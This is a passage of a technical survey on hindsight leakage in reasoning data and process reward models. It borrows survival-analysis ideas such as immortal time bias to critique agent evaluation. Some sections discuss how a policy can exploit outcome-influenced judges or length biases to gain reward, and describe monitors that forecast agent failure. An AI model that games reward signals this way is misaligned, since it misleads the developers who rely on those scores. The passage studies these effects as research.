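The numerator is the step's perplexity, which is 1 for a completely predictable step and grows as the step becomes less likely. The denominator uses the answer uncertainty, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer. Neither calculation includes the answer in the prompt. A routine step with a perplexity of 1.5 that leaves an answer uncertainty of 2 gets a ratio of about 0.75. "Try p = 5" might have a perplexity of 8 and leave an uncertainty of 0.05, which gives 133. HEAL removes the 20% of solutions with the highest peak ratios, ignoring the last two steps of each solution, where the answer is supposed to appear.

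The filter may discard some of the best solutions, because a genuine insight can also be surprising and determine the answer. Zhang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and chose the 20% threshold by testing several values on a separate set of problems.

To check the filter, they had a judge model inspect 30 solutions from each source and count those with invalid reasoning or shortcuts.

| Source | Invalid reasoning | Shortcut | Total out of 30 |
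|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided solutions | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer in the prompt, before filtering | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Answer in the prompt, after filtering | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Repaired solutions, before filtering | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Repaired solutions, after filtering | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Solutions that the filter removed | 7 | 10 | 17 |

The filter clearly removes many bad solutions, but the samples are so small that the fall from 8 to 3 could be chance. The judge also received the reference answer, so it may have overlooked steps that seem natural only to someone who knows the answer.

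A 14-billion-parameter student trained on HEAL's data averaged 58.9% on five test sets, compared with 51.1% for a student trained only on unaided solutions from the same number of teacher attempts. Without the filter, the HEAL student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.0% to 42.1%.

Three differences may explain why HEAL's student improved while Kim and colleagues' student collapsed after training on informed solutions. About 61% of HEAL's training solutions were unaided, and the teacher that wrote the informed ones had the answer but not a complete worked solution. HEAL's 14-billion-parameter student also started at 19% on AIME 2024, compared with 55% for Kim and colleagues' student, so it had much less reasoning ability to lose. HEAL has not been tested on a student like theirs with only informed solutions, so it is unclear how much the filter would protect such a student.

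### Research runs built back from a finished proposal

*IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) presents a dataset of 1,170 simulated research processes, each starting from a broad question and ending with an idea or a full research proposal. It builds each process backwards from an existing paper or proposal. If a single model read the proposal and invented the research leading up to it, the first searches might already use the name of the final method.

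Guo therefore divides the work between two models. The *Generator* searches, reads and writes notes using only the question, its work so far and the available tools. The *Advisor* has the final proposal and checks each part of the run. It uses a list of ideas and terms that may not appear before a certain stage. The search tools also exclude material newer than a set date. If the Generator searches for the full title of a paper that has not yet come up, for example, the Advisor can make it redo the step.

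These rules should catch most explicit leaks, but the Advisor can still influence the run through what it rejects. It also checks that the run stays close to the final proposal. Suppose a researcher who hasn't seen the proposal would choose the proposal's direction 60% of the time at each of five decisions. Only about 8% of such researchers would make all five choices. If the Advisor rejects the alternatives, nearly every recorded run will contain all five, although each choice looks reasonable on its own. A model trained on these runs may learn that research converges more reliably than it does.

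IdeaTrail partly allows for this by keeping the 482 of its 1,170 runs that end with a somewhat different idea. The other 688 continue to a full proposal. Guo acknowledges that the data may still be too coherent and contain too few failed explorations, because the Advisor works from a known end point. Guo has not yet tested whether training on the data improves a research agent. Such a test would need questions whose eventual answers were not used to build the runs, and would have to measure whether the agent still explores alternatives when the evidence leaves several open.

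## The same error in survival analysis

In the early 1970s, statisticians found an error in medical research much like hindsight leakage. Researchers had grouped patients by something that happened to them later, then compared the groups from the beginning, which made a treatment look far better than the data justified. Statisticians have since developed ways to avoid this error in survival analysis, and most of them also apply to the steps of a trajectory.

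### Hazards, survival curves and risk sets

Survival analysis studies the time until an event, such as death or a relapse. Its basic quantity is the *hazard*, the probability that the event happens at time t given that it has not happened before:

h(t) = Pr(event at t | no event before t).

The *survival curve* S(t) gives the probability of getting past time t without the event. A patient who survives three years has survived the first, then the second, then the third, so

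S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

The *risk set* at time t is everyone who could still have the event and whom the researchers are still following. Dividing the number of events at t by the size of the risk set estimates the hazard. *Censoring* happens when researchers stop following someone before the event, for example because the patient moves away or the study ends.

Suppose 20 of 100 patients die in the first year, 40 of the survivors then move away, and 8 of the remaining 40 die in the second year. The hazard is 20% in each year, so two-year survival is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Counting the patients who moved as survivors would give 72%, and leaving them out altogether would give 53%.

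The 64% is correct only if the patients who moved had the same prospects as those who stayed. This assumption may well fail for agent runs that hit a step limit, because a stuck agent is more likely to use up its steps.

*Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* (Andersen, Pohar Perme and colleagues, 2020) defines the hazard at time t using everything observed about a patient up to just before t. The equivalent history for a trajectory is its prefix.

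### The Stanford heart transplants

The Stanford Heart Transplant Program accepted patients with end-stage heart disease, who then waited for a donor, usually for a few weeks to several months. Of the 103 patients in its best-known dataset, 69 received a heart and 34 did not. The first analysts measured survival in both groups from the day of acceptance and found that recipients lived much longer.

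A patient had to survive the wait to receive a heart, and the main reason for not receiving one was dying before a donor became available. Every death during the wait therefore counted as a death in the untreated group. The statistician Mitchell Gail pointed this out in 1972. Statisticians now call the wait *immortal time*, because nobody in the transplant group could have died during it, and they call the resulting false advantage *immortal time bias*.

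On the day of acceptance, nobody could have known which group a patient belonged to. The label "transplanted" depended on a later event, but the analysts also applied it to the days the patient spent waiting.

Wang, Peduzzi and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the Stanford data using several methods in *Statistical Methods for Accommodating Immortal Time*. The table gives the hazard of death with a transplant divided by the hazard without one, adjusted for age and earlier surgery. A ratio below 1 favours transplants.

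| Method | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ever against never transplanted, from acceptance | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Same groups, but leaving out the wait of transplanted patients | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.42 |
| Treatment status updated on the day of the operation | 0.92 | 0.51 to 1.66 |
| Groups fixed at day 20, survivors only | 1.36 | 0.77 to 2.42 |
| Groups fixed at day 40, survivors only | 0.91 | 0.50 to 1.65 |
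| Groups fixed at day 60, survivors only | 0.62 | 0.30 to 1.28 |

The original comparison suggests that a transplant cuts the hazard by about 80%. This effect nearly disappears when the analysis updates treatment status over time. The data show that the apparent benefit came mostly from how the analysts formed the groups, but the intervals are wide and don't rule out a real benefit.

Excluding the wait before treatment from the analysis hardly reduces the bias, because the early deaths are still counted in the untreated group. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* makes the same point in general terms.

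The bias can reverse the sign of an effect. Wang, Peduzzi and colleagues simulated a harmful treatment that raised the hazard by 65%. When three-quarters of patients were due to start treatment at some point, comparing those who ever started with those who never did made the treatment appear to lower the hazard by about 59%.

Immortal time bias also occurs outside medicine. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, describe a study that found that actors who won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than their less successful peers. Winners had to live long enough to win, and a later analysis that accounted for this found no significant difference.

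### Using only the past

Andersen and Keiding, in *Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multistate models*, propose three simple principles for checking whether a quantity in survival analysis has a practical meaning. One is not to condition on the future. Andersen, Pohar Perme and colleagues apply this rule to data preparation, where a variable's value at time t may reflect only what happened before t, even if the analyst already has the later records.

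The most direct way to follow the rule is to use a *time-dependent covariate*, a variable whose value can change during follow-up. A patient counts as untreated until the operation and as treated afterwards, so the days of waiting count toward the untreated group. In simulations by Wang, Peduzzi and colleagues, this method removed almost all the bias.

*Landmark analysis* fixes a day in advance, called the landmark, keeps only the patients who are still alive then, and groups them by their treatment up to that day, ignoring later changes. The method is simple, but its results apply only to people who survive to the landmark. Wang, Peduzzi and colleagues describe a study of implanted defibrillators in dialysis patients in which only 7,853 of 30,230 patients were alive at the landmark, 30 days after admission. The results also depend on the day chosen, as the three landmark results for Stanford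 show.

A landmark can also leave some of the bias in place. In *Infectious Burden and Immortal-Time Bias During AML Induction* (2026), leukaemia patients who developed an infection during treatment appeared to have less than half the hazard of death of those who did not (hazard ratio 0.45). Five of the six patients who died early did so before any infection could appear in their records. Landmarks at 14 and 30 days raised the ratio only to about 0.59, though its confidence interval then included 1.

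*Target trial emulation* addresses the error earlier, when researchers design the study. In *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to describe the randomised trial they would ideally run, then make their analysis of existing records match it. In a trial, researchers confirm that a patient is eligible, assign a treatment and start follow-up at the same moment, known as *time zero*. An analysis that aligns these three steps has no immortal time. In one study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, the hazard ratio was 0.56 with immortal time included and 1.12 when the researchers followed the design of a trial.

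Comparing treatment strategies is easy if the records show each patient's strategy at time zero. Tankpinou Zoumenou, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation*, give the example of surgery performed immediately after patients enter a study. It is harder to compare "surgery within six months" with "no surgery", because a patient who dies in month two without an operation fits both strategies.

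One solution is to enter one copy of each patient under each strategy. The death in month two then counts as a death under both. If a patient has an operation in month three, the researchers stop tracking the "no surgery" copy and give more weight to similar patients who are still following that strategy. If treatment depends on patients' health, the analysis also has to divide time into intervals short enough to establish whether a change in health or the treatment came first. Tankpinou Zoumenou and colleagues show that the usual copying method can still be biased when a treatment affects the outcome within the same interval.

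None of these methods corrects for ordinary confounding. If surgeons operate on the fittest patients, those patients will do better even in an analysis with no immortal time.

### A self-check that does nothing

The transplant error is easy to reproduce with agents. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and at each step the agent has a 10% chance of making an error that ends the run, such as deleting files it needs. After step 5, half the agents still running perform a self-check that has no effect. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 runs.

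| | With a self-check | Without a self-check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 295 | 705 |
| Ended by step 5 | 0 | 410 |
| Still running after step 5 | 295 | 295 |
| Successful | 174 | 174 |
| Success rate, all runs | 59% | 25% |
| Success rate, runs still going after step 5 | 59% | 59% |

Across all runs, the self-check appears to more than double the success rate. The whole difference comes from the 410 runs that ended before they could perform one. It disappears in a landmark analysis, which compares only the runs that were still going after step 5.

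Treating the self-check as a time-dependent covariate gives the same answer. The runs with a self-check have 121 errors in 2,685 steps (4.5%), and the others have 530 in 3,828 (13.9%). But 1,476 of the steps in the first group came before the self-check, and none of them contains an error. Moving them to the unchecked group makes the rates 121 in 1,209 and 530 in 5,304, which are both 10%. Dropping them instead would leave 10% against 13.9%, for the same reason that leaving out the wait did not fix the transplant analysis.

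Comparing cases by a total that builds up over time can produce the same error. Andersen, Pohar Perme and colleagues describe a claim that cancer patients did better the more of a drug they received in total. The effect came entirely from immortal time, because patients who died early could not have received much. Similarly, agents that run many tests may succeed more often partly because a run has to last a while to contain many tests.

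When developers reward self-checks because runs that contain them succeed more often, they are therefore rewarding survival to step 5. A PRM that estimates value from the prefix alone avoids this mistake because it compares a prefix that ends in a self-check with other prefixes that reached the same step. It gives both a value of 59%.

### The first error as the event

In a mathematical solution, the first wrong step can be treated as the equivalent of death. A solution stays in the risk set while all its steps so far are correct, and the hazard at step t is the probability that step t is wrong given that all earlier steps are correct. In the algebra example, the first wrong step is step 3, so the solution is no longer in the risk set at steps 4 and 5.

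Lightman and colleagues had labellers stop at the first wrong step in the main phase of PRM800K for two reasons. First, this takes a similar amount of work to judging a whole solution without an answer to check against, because both tasks require finding the first mistake. Second, it keeps the comparison with outcome labels simple, because step labels add only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect solution and add nothing for a correct one.

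This stopping rule is right for estimating a hazard. It also justifies multiplying all the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues do, because the product of the probabilities of avoiding a first error at each step is the survival curve. If each of ten steps has a hazard of 10%, each step should score 0.9, and the probability that the entire solution is correct is the product of the scores, about 0.35.

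The scores mislead a developer who reads each one as the probability that the solution is correct up to that point. Of 1,000 such solutions, only 387 reach step 10 without an error, so only those have a label for that step. About 90% of these labels are positive, although only 35% of all the solutions are correct through step 10. In PRM800K's second phase, 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct, but only 13.2% of the solutions ended with the right answer. A PRM trained on these labels learns nothing directly about steps that follow an error, so its scores for those steps are extrapolations.

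The average hazard can also change because the mix of solutions in the risk set changes. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a hazard of 5% at every step, and half are hard, with a hazard of 20%. The average hazard falls from 12.5% at step 1 to 7.6% at step 10, even though no problem's hazard has changed, because by then most of the remaining solutions are to easy problems. Andersen, Pohar Perme and colleagues give a related reason not to read hazard ratios as causal effects, which is that the treated and untreated survivors may no longer be comparable later in a study.

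### Choosing solutions by how they ended

Even if every label in a dataset is correct, the dataset can still depend on how the solutions ended, because someone has to choose which solutions to label. In the first phase of PRM800K, 85.1% of the solutions ended correctly. Each solution continued from a step that a labeller had approved, so this figure is not the policy's natural success rate.

In the second phase, Lightman and colleagues looked for wrong solutions that their PRM scored highly. In each of ten rounds, they sampled several solutions per problem, ranked them with the current PRM, and gave labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers. They then retrained the PRM on the new labels. The 13.2% of solutions with correct answers were ones they had added deliberately or that the automatic grader had mistakenly marked wrong.

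The ten-step example shows how selecting failures can distort a hazard. The probability that the first error comes at step t is 0.1 × 0.9ᵗ⁻¹. The probability that a solution is still correct before step t but goes wrong by step 10 is 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ − 0.9¹⁰. If a developer keeps only the failed solutions, the apparent hazard is the first quantity divided by the second:

h′(t) = 0.1 × 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ / (0.9ᵗ⁻¹ − 0.9¹⁰) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9¹¹⁻ᵗ).

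| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hazard | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Apparent hazard in failed solutions | 15% | 16% | 18% | 19% | 21% | 24% | 29% | 37% | 53% | 100% |

The apparent hazard reaches 100% because a solution that is bound to fail within ten steps and survives the first nine must fail at the tenth. If 13.2% of the selected solutions are correct, as in PRM800K's second phase, the apparent hazard rises much less, from 13% at step 1 to 28% at step 10.

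These figures illustrate the effect but do not measure it in PRM800K. Its solutions vary in length and difficulty, and the researchers also selected them by PRM score. More importantly, the selection does not change whether a step is valid. A PRM that could check every step would give the same scores whichever solutions it had trained on. The distortion affects steps whose validity the PRM cannot determine from their content. For those steps, its best estimate is how often similar steps were wrong in the training data.

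To avoid this problem with their ORM, Lightman and colleagues did not train it on PRM800K's solutions alone, since so many had wrong answers. For PRMs, they found that choosing which solutions to label helped. In a smaller experiment, they made 80% of the training solutions convincing ones with wrong answers, and used their large PRM instead of people to label them all. By their estimate, this was 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions.

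However, the experiment measured success by how well the PRM chose among 500 solutions to the same problem. If selection makes the PRM too pessimistic about all of them to a similar degree, their ranking barely changes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that convincing failures are useful for choosing solutions, but little evidence about whether nine in ten steps scored 0.9 are correct.

### Survival models in AI research

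Some AI researchers have adopted these tools explicitly. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build a PRM around the hazard in a method they call *conditional reward modelling*. The event is the solution's entry into a "wrong state", from which it can no longer reach the correct answer. The model reads the problem and the steps so far, and predicts h(t), the probability that the solution enters a wrong state at step t given that it has not done so before. The reward for the step is the resulting change in the logarithm of the survival curve:

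rₜ = log S(t) − log S(t − 1) = log(1 − h(t)).

The rewards for a complete solution therefore add up to log S(T), the logarithm of the estimated probability that its final answer is correct. A step with a hazard of 10% gets a reward of −0.11, and a step with a hazard of 60% gets −0.92. Since every reward is zero or negative, a policy cannot raise its total by padding a solution with extra steps.

Training maximises S(T) for a correct solution. For a failed solution that goes wrong at step z, it maximises the probability of that outcome, h(z) × S(z − 1). These terms are standard in a survival model, but Zhang, Shan and colleagues add a third that maximises 1 − S(T) for failed solutions, which counts the failure twice. In the ten-step example, a model that fitted a single hazard to all the steps would estimate it at about 14% instead of 10%. The ranking of solutions might not get worse, but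 the outputs would no longer be accurate probabilities.

The event in this method also differs from the first invalid step. The definition treats every solution with a correct answer as free of wrong states, so a lucky guess or a pair of errors that cancel never counts as an event. The training labels come from Math-Shepherd, which counts a step as wrong if every rollout from it fails. The model therefore learns something closer to a step's value than to its validity.

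Conditional reward modelling chose a correct solution for 56.6% of the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had set aside for testing, when selecting from 32 solutions per problem by a 3-billion-parameter policy. The best alternative scored 55.2%, a difference of seven problems. With only eight solutions per problem, an ordinary PRM did slightly better than conditional reward modelling. All the reward models used the same training data, so the result modestly supports the method.

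Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, use a fixed time window to train a monitor that warns when an agent is about to fail. For a run of length T and a window of H steps, the label for the prefix ending at step t is

y = 1 if the run failed and T − t ≤ H, and 0 otherwise.

With a window of three steps, the last four prefixes of a failed 20-step run are positive and the first 16 are negative, even if the agent made its decisive mistake at step 5. The label depends on the run's outcome and length, which are unavailable to the monitor during the run, but this is legitimate because the target is a forecast. At each step, the monitor estimates the chance that a run still in progress will fail within the window, much as a doctor might update a patient's prognosis at a landmark. As Huang and colleagues note, the label does not indicate whether the current action is correct.

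They tested the monitor on recorded runs from four agent benchmarks and trained a separate version for each window. It ranked failing prefixes above safe ones better than any competing method in all 24 settings. Longer windows gave earlier warnings. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the monitor with a three-step window caught 51% of failed runs, and its first warning in those runs came with an average of about 7% of the run left. With an unlimited window, it caught 66%, with about 61% left. Every test task also appeared in training, so it is unclear how well the monitor would work on new tasks.

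Warning signs just before a failure are also weak evidence about its cause. Andersen, Pohar Perme and colleagues tell analysts to be suspicious of variables that change shortly before the event, such as medication that is switched when a dying patient enters a hospice. Similarly, when an agent hands its task over to a person near the end of a failed run, the handover may predict the failure even though the trouble began earlier.

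Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, apply survival analysis to agents in a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a reward of 1 and stop, or keep waiting for a reward of 2 at the end. The event was taking the early reward, and the researchers treated agents that waited to the end as censored. They ran 84,540 trials with eight models and estimated the hazard at each step with the model

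log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = αₜ + X · β,

where αₜ allows every step its own baseline and X describes the experimental conditions, such as whether the agent could see what other agents were doing.

The methods in these three papers do not include a test for immortal time bias. Conditional reward modelling and PrefixGuard have little need of one for their main results, because they predict an event from the prefix and do not compare groups of runs formed later. PrefixGuard's evaluation may be an exception, because it counts a failed run as caught if a warning comes at any point before the end, so longer runs have more chances to trigger one. If failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, length alone could account for some of the detections.

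Bogdanov and colleagues avoid the bias in their main comparisons by assigning every condition before the first step, including whether an agent had to use a self-questioning tool or could choose to. This is equivalent to fixing the treatment strategy at time zero. Comparing agents that ever used the tool with agents that never did would have repeated the transplant error, because an agent that waits longer has more opportunities to use the tool.

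Their analysis of the agents' reasoning is weaker. They collected the reasoning that agents wrote just before taking the early reward, and found contradictions in 0.8% of early cases and 2.8% of late ones. This describes how agents explain giving up at different times, but it can't show that contradictory reasoning makes an agent more likely to give up. That would require comparing these agents with others in the same risk set that kept waiting.

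### Where the analogy breaks down

The developer's biggest advantage over a survival researcher is being able to save an agent's state after step 5 and continue from it many times, as rollout methods already do to estimate value. Researchers cannot replay a patient's life, so they have to imagine the trial they could not run. The developer could test the self-check by continuing each saved prefix with and without it. Both continuations have the same history, so neither immortal time nor ordinary confounding can explain a difference between them. This works only if the developer can restore the environment, which may be impossible once an agent has sent an email or changed a live database.

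Unlike a patient who has died, a run can also continue after a fatal mistake. In the self-check example, fatal errors ended the run, so failed runs had no chance to perform a check. But a policy that makes an algebra mistake usually keeps writing and may well check its work later. If half the runs performed the useless check, regardless of whether they had already gone wrong, runs with and without the check would both succeed 35% of the time and there would be no bias. A developer therefore needs to find out whether failed runs could still have taken the step before correcting for immortal time.

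An agent can undo an error, so errors differ from deaths in survival analysis, which are permanent. Suppose that each step of a correct run has a 10% chance of introducing an error, and that each step of a run with an error has a 30% chance of repairing it. After ten steps, only 35% of runs have never had an error, but 75% are free of errors. Multiplying each step's chance of avoiding a first error gives the 35% figure, which greatly underestimates the success rate. Andersen, Pohar Perme and colleagues describe multi-state models, in which people can fall ill and recover. These models suit agents better than a simple survival curve.

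The most serious difference is that a date of death does not depend on who reads the record, while the first error in a trajectory is a labeller's judgement. Two labellers who both know the ending may choose different steps. If knowing that a run failed leads labellers to place the error too early, the estimated hazard will be too high at early steps and too low at later ones, and no survival method will correct this.

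Medical studies can make the same error when they date a diagnosis. Andersen, Pohar Perme and colleagues describe studies that require two diagnoses of diabetes at least 30 days apart, to rule out coding mistakes. If researchers date the disease from the first diagnosis, whether an event is recorded on that date depends on what happened at least 30 days later. Pan and colleagues' labels for web agents also depend on later events, because an error counts as the key step only if the agent never corrects it. Dating the event to the error is reasonable when explaining a failure afterwards, but in a hazard model it breaks the rule against conditioning on the future, since nobody could know at the time of the error whether the agent would correct it.

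## Whether reward models and policies exploit leaked information

A label that depends on how a run ended does lasting harm only if training carries that dependence into the reward model or policy. A reward model can learn it from the prefix or from the complete solution, and a policy can then learn whatever behaviour the reward model or judge favours.

### Three routes to exploitation

Even when a PRM reads only the prefix, the prefix often contains clues to how the solution ends, such as the problem's difficulty, the writing style or the length of the steps. If labellers marked down valid steps in failed solutions, the PRM learns to give low scores to valid steps that appear with the same clues.

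A scorer that reads the complete solution can see later steps directly, so it doesn't need clues about them. The generative PRMs in *ScalePRM* receive the problem and the entire solution, then write a verdict on each step and on the final answer. BiPRM has the same access because it reads solutions in both directions. With either design, the verdict on step 1 can depend on step 10.

A policy can exploit a leak without access to the leaked fact. If a judge approves steps more readily in runs that end well, the policy gets more reward by making its runs look successful, or by writing steps that convince a reader who already has the answer.

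| Route | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A PRM infers the likely outcome from the prefix | Labels that depend on the outcome, and a prefix that helps predict it | Shown for rollout labels, untested for human labels |
| A scorer uses the ending to judge earlier steps | Access to the complete solution | Suggested |
| A policy adapts to a judge influenced by outcomes | Influence over what the judge responds to, and credit for that influence | Shown that policies exploit step scores, suggested that leaked information is a cause |

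The evidence for rollout labels comes from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. A PRM trained on rollout labels rejected far more correct olympiad-level solutions than a PRM trained on a judge model's labels for the same training solutions. Both PRMs scored prefixes, so the rollout-trained PRM had learned to recognise problems on which the sampler tends to fail.

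### Low scores at the final answer

The Alibaba team also recorded which step of a solution got the lowest score. This step matters most in best-of-N selection if the developer multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum. EurusPRM-Stage1, EurusPRM-Stage2, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B each gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses. The share was much lower for the team's own two PRMs. The team concludes that optimising PRMs for best-of-N selection makes them more like ORMs.

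A simpler explanation is that the scores accurately forecast success, which would produce much the same pattern. The forecast is usually lowest at the end of a failed solution, once the wrong answer appears, and ends high in a successful one. The lowest score should therefore fall on the final step in about as many responses as fail. Majority voting over the same responses was right 66.2% of the time, so probably at least a third of the individual responses were wrong, and a share a little above 40% would not be surprising.

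The four PRMs also learned from rollouts, outcomes or other estimates of success. The finding is good evidence that their scores measure value, but it doesn't show that tuning for best-of-N changed what they measure.

The practical damage is easier to see in solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. The table shows how often each PRM located the wrong step, averaged over three sets of harder problems. It omits grade-school problems, which had only seven such solutions.

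| PRM | Source of its training labels | Wrong steps located |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 13.7% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Estimates of eventual success | 18.0% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Outcomes | 21.8% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Outcomes and a stronger model's judgements | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and a judge model, where they agreed | 57.5% |

A value model that gives these solutions high scores correctly predicts their outcomes, but a developer who uses the same scores to find errors will miss most of them.

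### Removing the question, the steps or the ending

Deleting part of a scorer's input is a more direct way to find out what it relies on. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, did this mainly with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, taking the last step's score as the solution's score. They removed the question, the first half of the steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer, and measured how much the score changed.

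Removing the question generally changed the score least. Removing the second half of the solution often changed it more than removing the first half, and keeping only the answer changed it most. This is evidence against the simplest form of exploitation, in which the PRM's score depends only on whether the final answer is right. In that case, the answer alone would have earned about the same score as the full solution.

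The larger effect of cutting the second half is harder to interpret. The cut removes both the final answer and the steps leading up to it, and the model must then predict the outcome of an unfinished solution instead of judging a finished one. Scores would therefore change even for a value model that used no leaked information.

The PRM also chose solutions nearly as well without the question. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 64.4% on four mathematics test sets without the PRM. Using the PRM to choose among 16 solutions raised this to 66.5%, or 66.1% if the PRM never received the question and 65.5% if it received only the second half of each solution. But replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores a great deal, especially on grade-school problems. Xu and colleagues conclude that the PRM mostly checks whether its input is consistent. Without the question,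 such a PRM could not determine whether 2(p + 3) + 3p = 31 is the right equation for the pens and notebooks, but it could detect that the next line doesn't follow from it.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) paired solutions with unrelated questions and found that the effect on scores depended on the PRM. The scores of a 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM typically fell by about 0.8, while those of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B mostly stayed high. The Qwen PRM also located the most wrong steps in the table above, so a PRM can be relatively good at finding errors in a derivation without detecting that the derivation answers a different question.

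None of these tests isolates the effect of the final answer, which would require keeping every step and replacing only the answer. A scorer that reads only prefixes would give the earlier steps the same scores, because it doesn't see the answer when it scores them, so only the last score could change. If a scorer reads the complete solution, any change in the earlier scores would be hindsight leakage, because the new answer doesn't affect whether those steps are valid.

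### Label imbalance and length

High scores for wrong steps can also have causes unrelated to leakage. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, trace them partly to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are. When a PRM can't distinguish correct steps from wrong ones, its best prediction is close to this base rate, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so it accepts doubtful steps. On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps and rejected only 4.3% of the correct ones.

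Imbalance would have this effect even if every label were correct and every labeller had read only the prefix. An overall rate of 69.3% could come from either imbalance or leaked outcomes. Imbalance should make a PRM lenient towards doubtful steps in general, while leaked outcomes should make it especially lenient towards wrong steps in solutions that are likely to succeed.

Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps for the same prefix, one correct and one wrong. The loss for a pair is

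−log σ(r_correct − r_wrong),

where r is the score of each step. Only the difference matters, so the PRM gains nothing by giving both steps a high score. PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%.

Another of their experiments suggests that imbalance is not the whole explanation. When they trained the PRM on an enlarged set of paired steps but scored each step separately, as usual, it still accepted 67.0% of the wrong steps. If a shortage of wrong steps had been the main problem, adding them should have helped more. The original PRM was also trained on a different dataset, so the proportions in PRM800K are only indirect evidence about it.

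PRISM gets enough wrong steps by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as a wrong continuation of an earlier prefix. In the algebra problem, "p = 5" written straight after step 1 would be one example. A PRM trained this way should penalise a policy for stating the answer before deriving it. But some later steps are legitimate shortcuts. A solver can go directly from 2(p + 3) + 3p = 31 to 5p = 25, and if the recorded solution takes an extra line to get there, PRISM labels the shorter route as wrong. Such labels may explain some of the additional correct steps that the PRM rejects.

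Length is another possible clue. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) lengthened steps without changing their content, either by repeating them or by having a model rewrite them more wordily. The longer versions got higher scores. In one test, a PRM trained on human labels chose among 16 solutions to each problem, half of which were lengthened copies. Correcting for length reduced the average length of the chosen solutions from 440 tokens to 258 and raised accuracy from 57.9% to 61.5%.

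Tiwari and colleagues found almost no such effect in their two PRMs. Rephrasing a solution or changing its wordiness moved the score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. Both results may be right, because the two studies used different PRMs and repeating an entire step is a cruder change than rewording it.

A preference for long steps could come from leaked outcomes if longer steps were more common in successful solutions and the labels favoured those solutions. It could also come from annotators who like detailed explanations. Zheng and colleagues corrected for length in PRMs trained on human labels and on rollout labels, but both kinds of label draw on the reference answer, so the comparison can't show whether leakage contributes to the preference.

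### Step judgements learned from outcomes alone

Leaked outcomes do not always corrupt step scores, even when a model is trained only on outcomes. On grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues found that the predictions of their outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels used to train it only 77% of the time.

Arithmetic explains part of this. An ORM learns the average of its outcome labels, so it classifies a step as correct when that average is above one half. Suppose 70% of prefixes are valid and solutions with an invalid prefix succeed 5% of the time.

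| Success rate from a valid prefix | ORM's verdict on valid prefixes | Agreement with step labels | Agreement with outcome labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Correct | 100% | 84.5% |
| 30% | Incorrect | 30% | 77.5% |

On easy problems, a perfect predictor of success labels steps the same way as a perfect judge of validity, and the remaining disagreement with the outcome labels is due to chance. On hard problems, such a predictor rejects every valid step.

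However, Uesato and colleagues' problems were not easy for their policy. They collected step labels only for problems on which its most common answer was wrong, and apparently drew the solutions in this comparison from such problems too. Success rates on those problems cannot have been much above one half at the start. An ORM that could recognise them as hard would have rejected many valid steps. The high agreement suggests that the ORM responded to the steps themselves. The researchers also explain it this way, suspecting that the model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer.

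Another of their results supports this. When the researchers chose solutions by majority vote, 11.4% of those with correct answers contained a wrong step. Choosing with the ORM reduced that rate to 4.4%, close to the 3.5% for a PRM trained on human labels. An ORM that checked only the answer could not have reduced it, because all of these solutions had correct answers.

The researchers warn against generalising, since wrong steps rarely lead to right answers in grade-school mathematics. Later results are mixed. The Alibaba team found that a 72-billion-parameter ORM located errors better than several smaller PRMs, with a ProcessBench score of 38.9 against 31.5 for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B. In two case studies from their work on conditional reward modelling, Zhang and colleagues found that an ORM's step scores fluctuated and poorly matched the steps' correctness. They chose these cases to show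 their own method's advantages, so the cases are weaker evidence.

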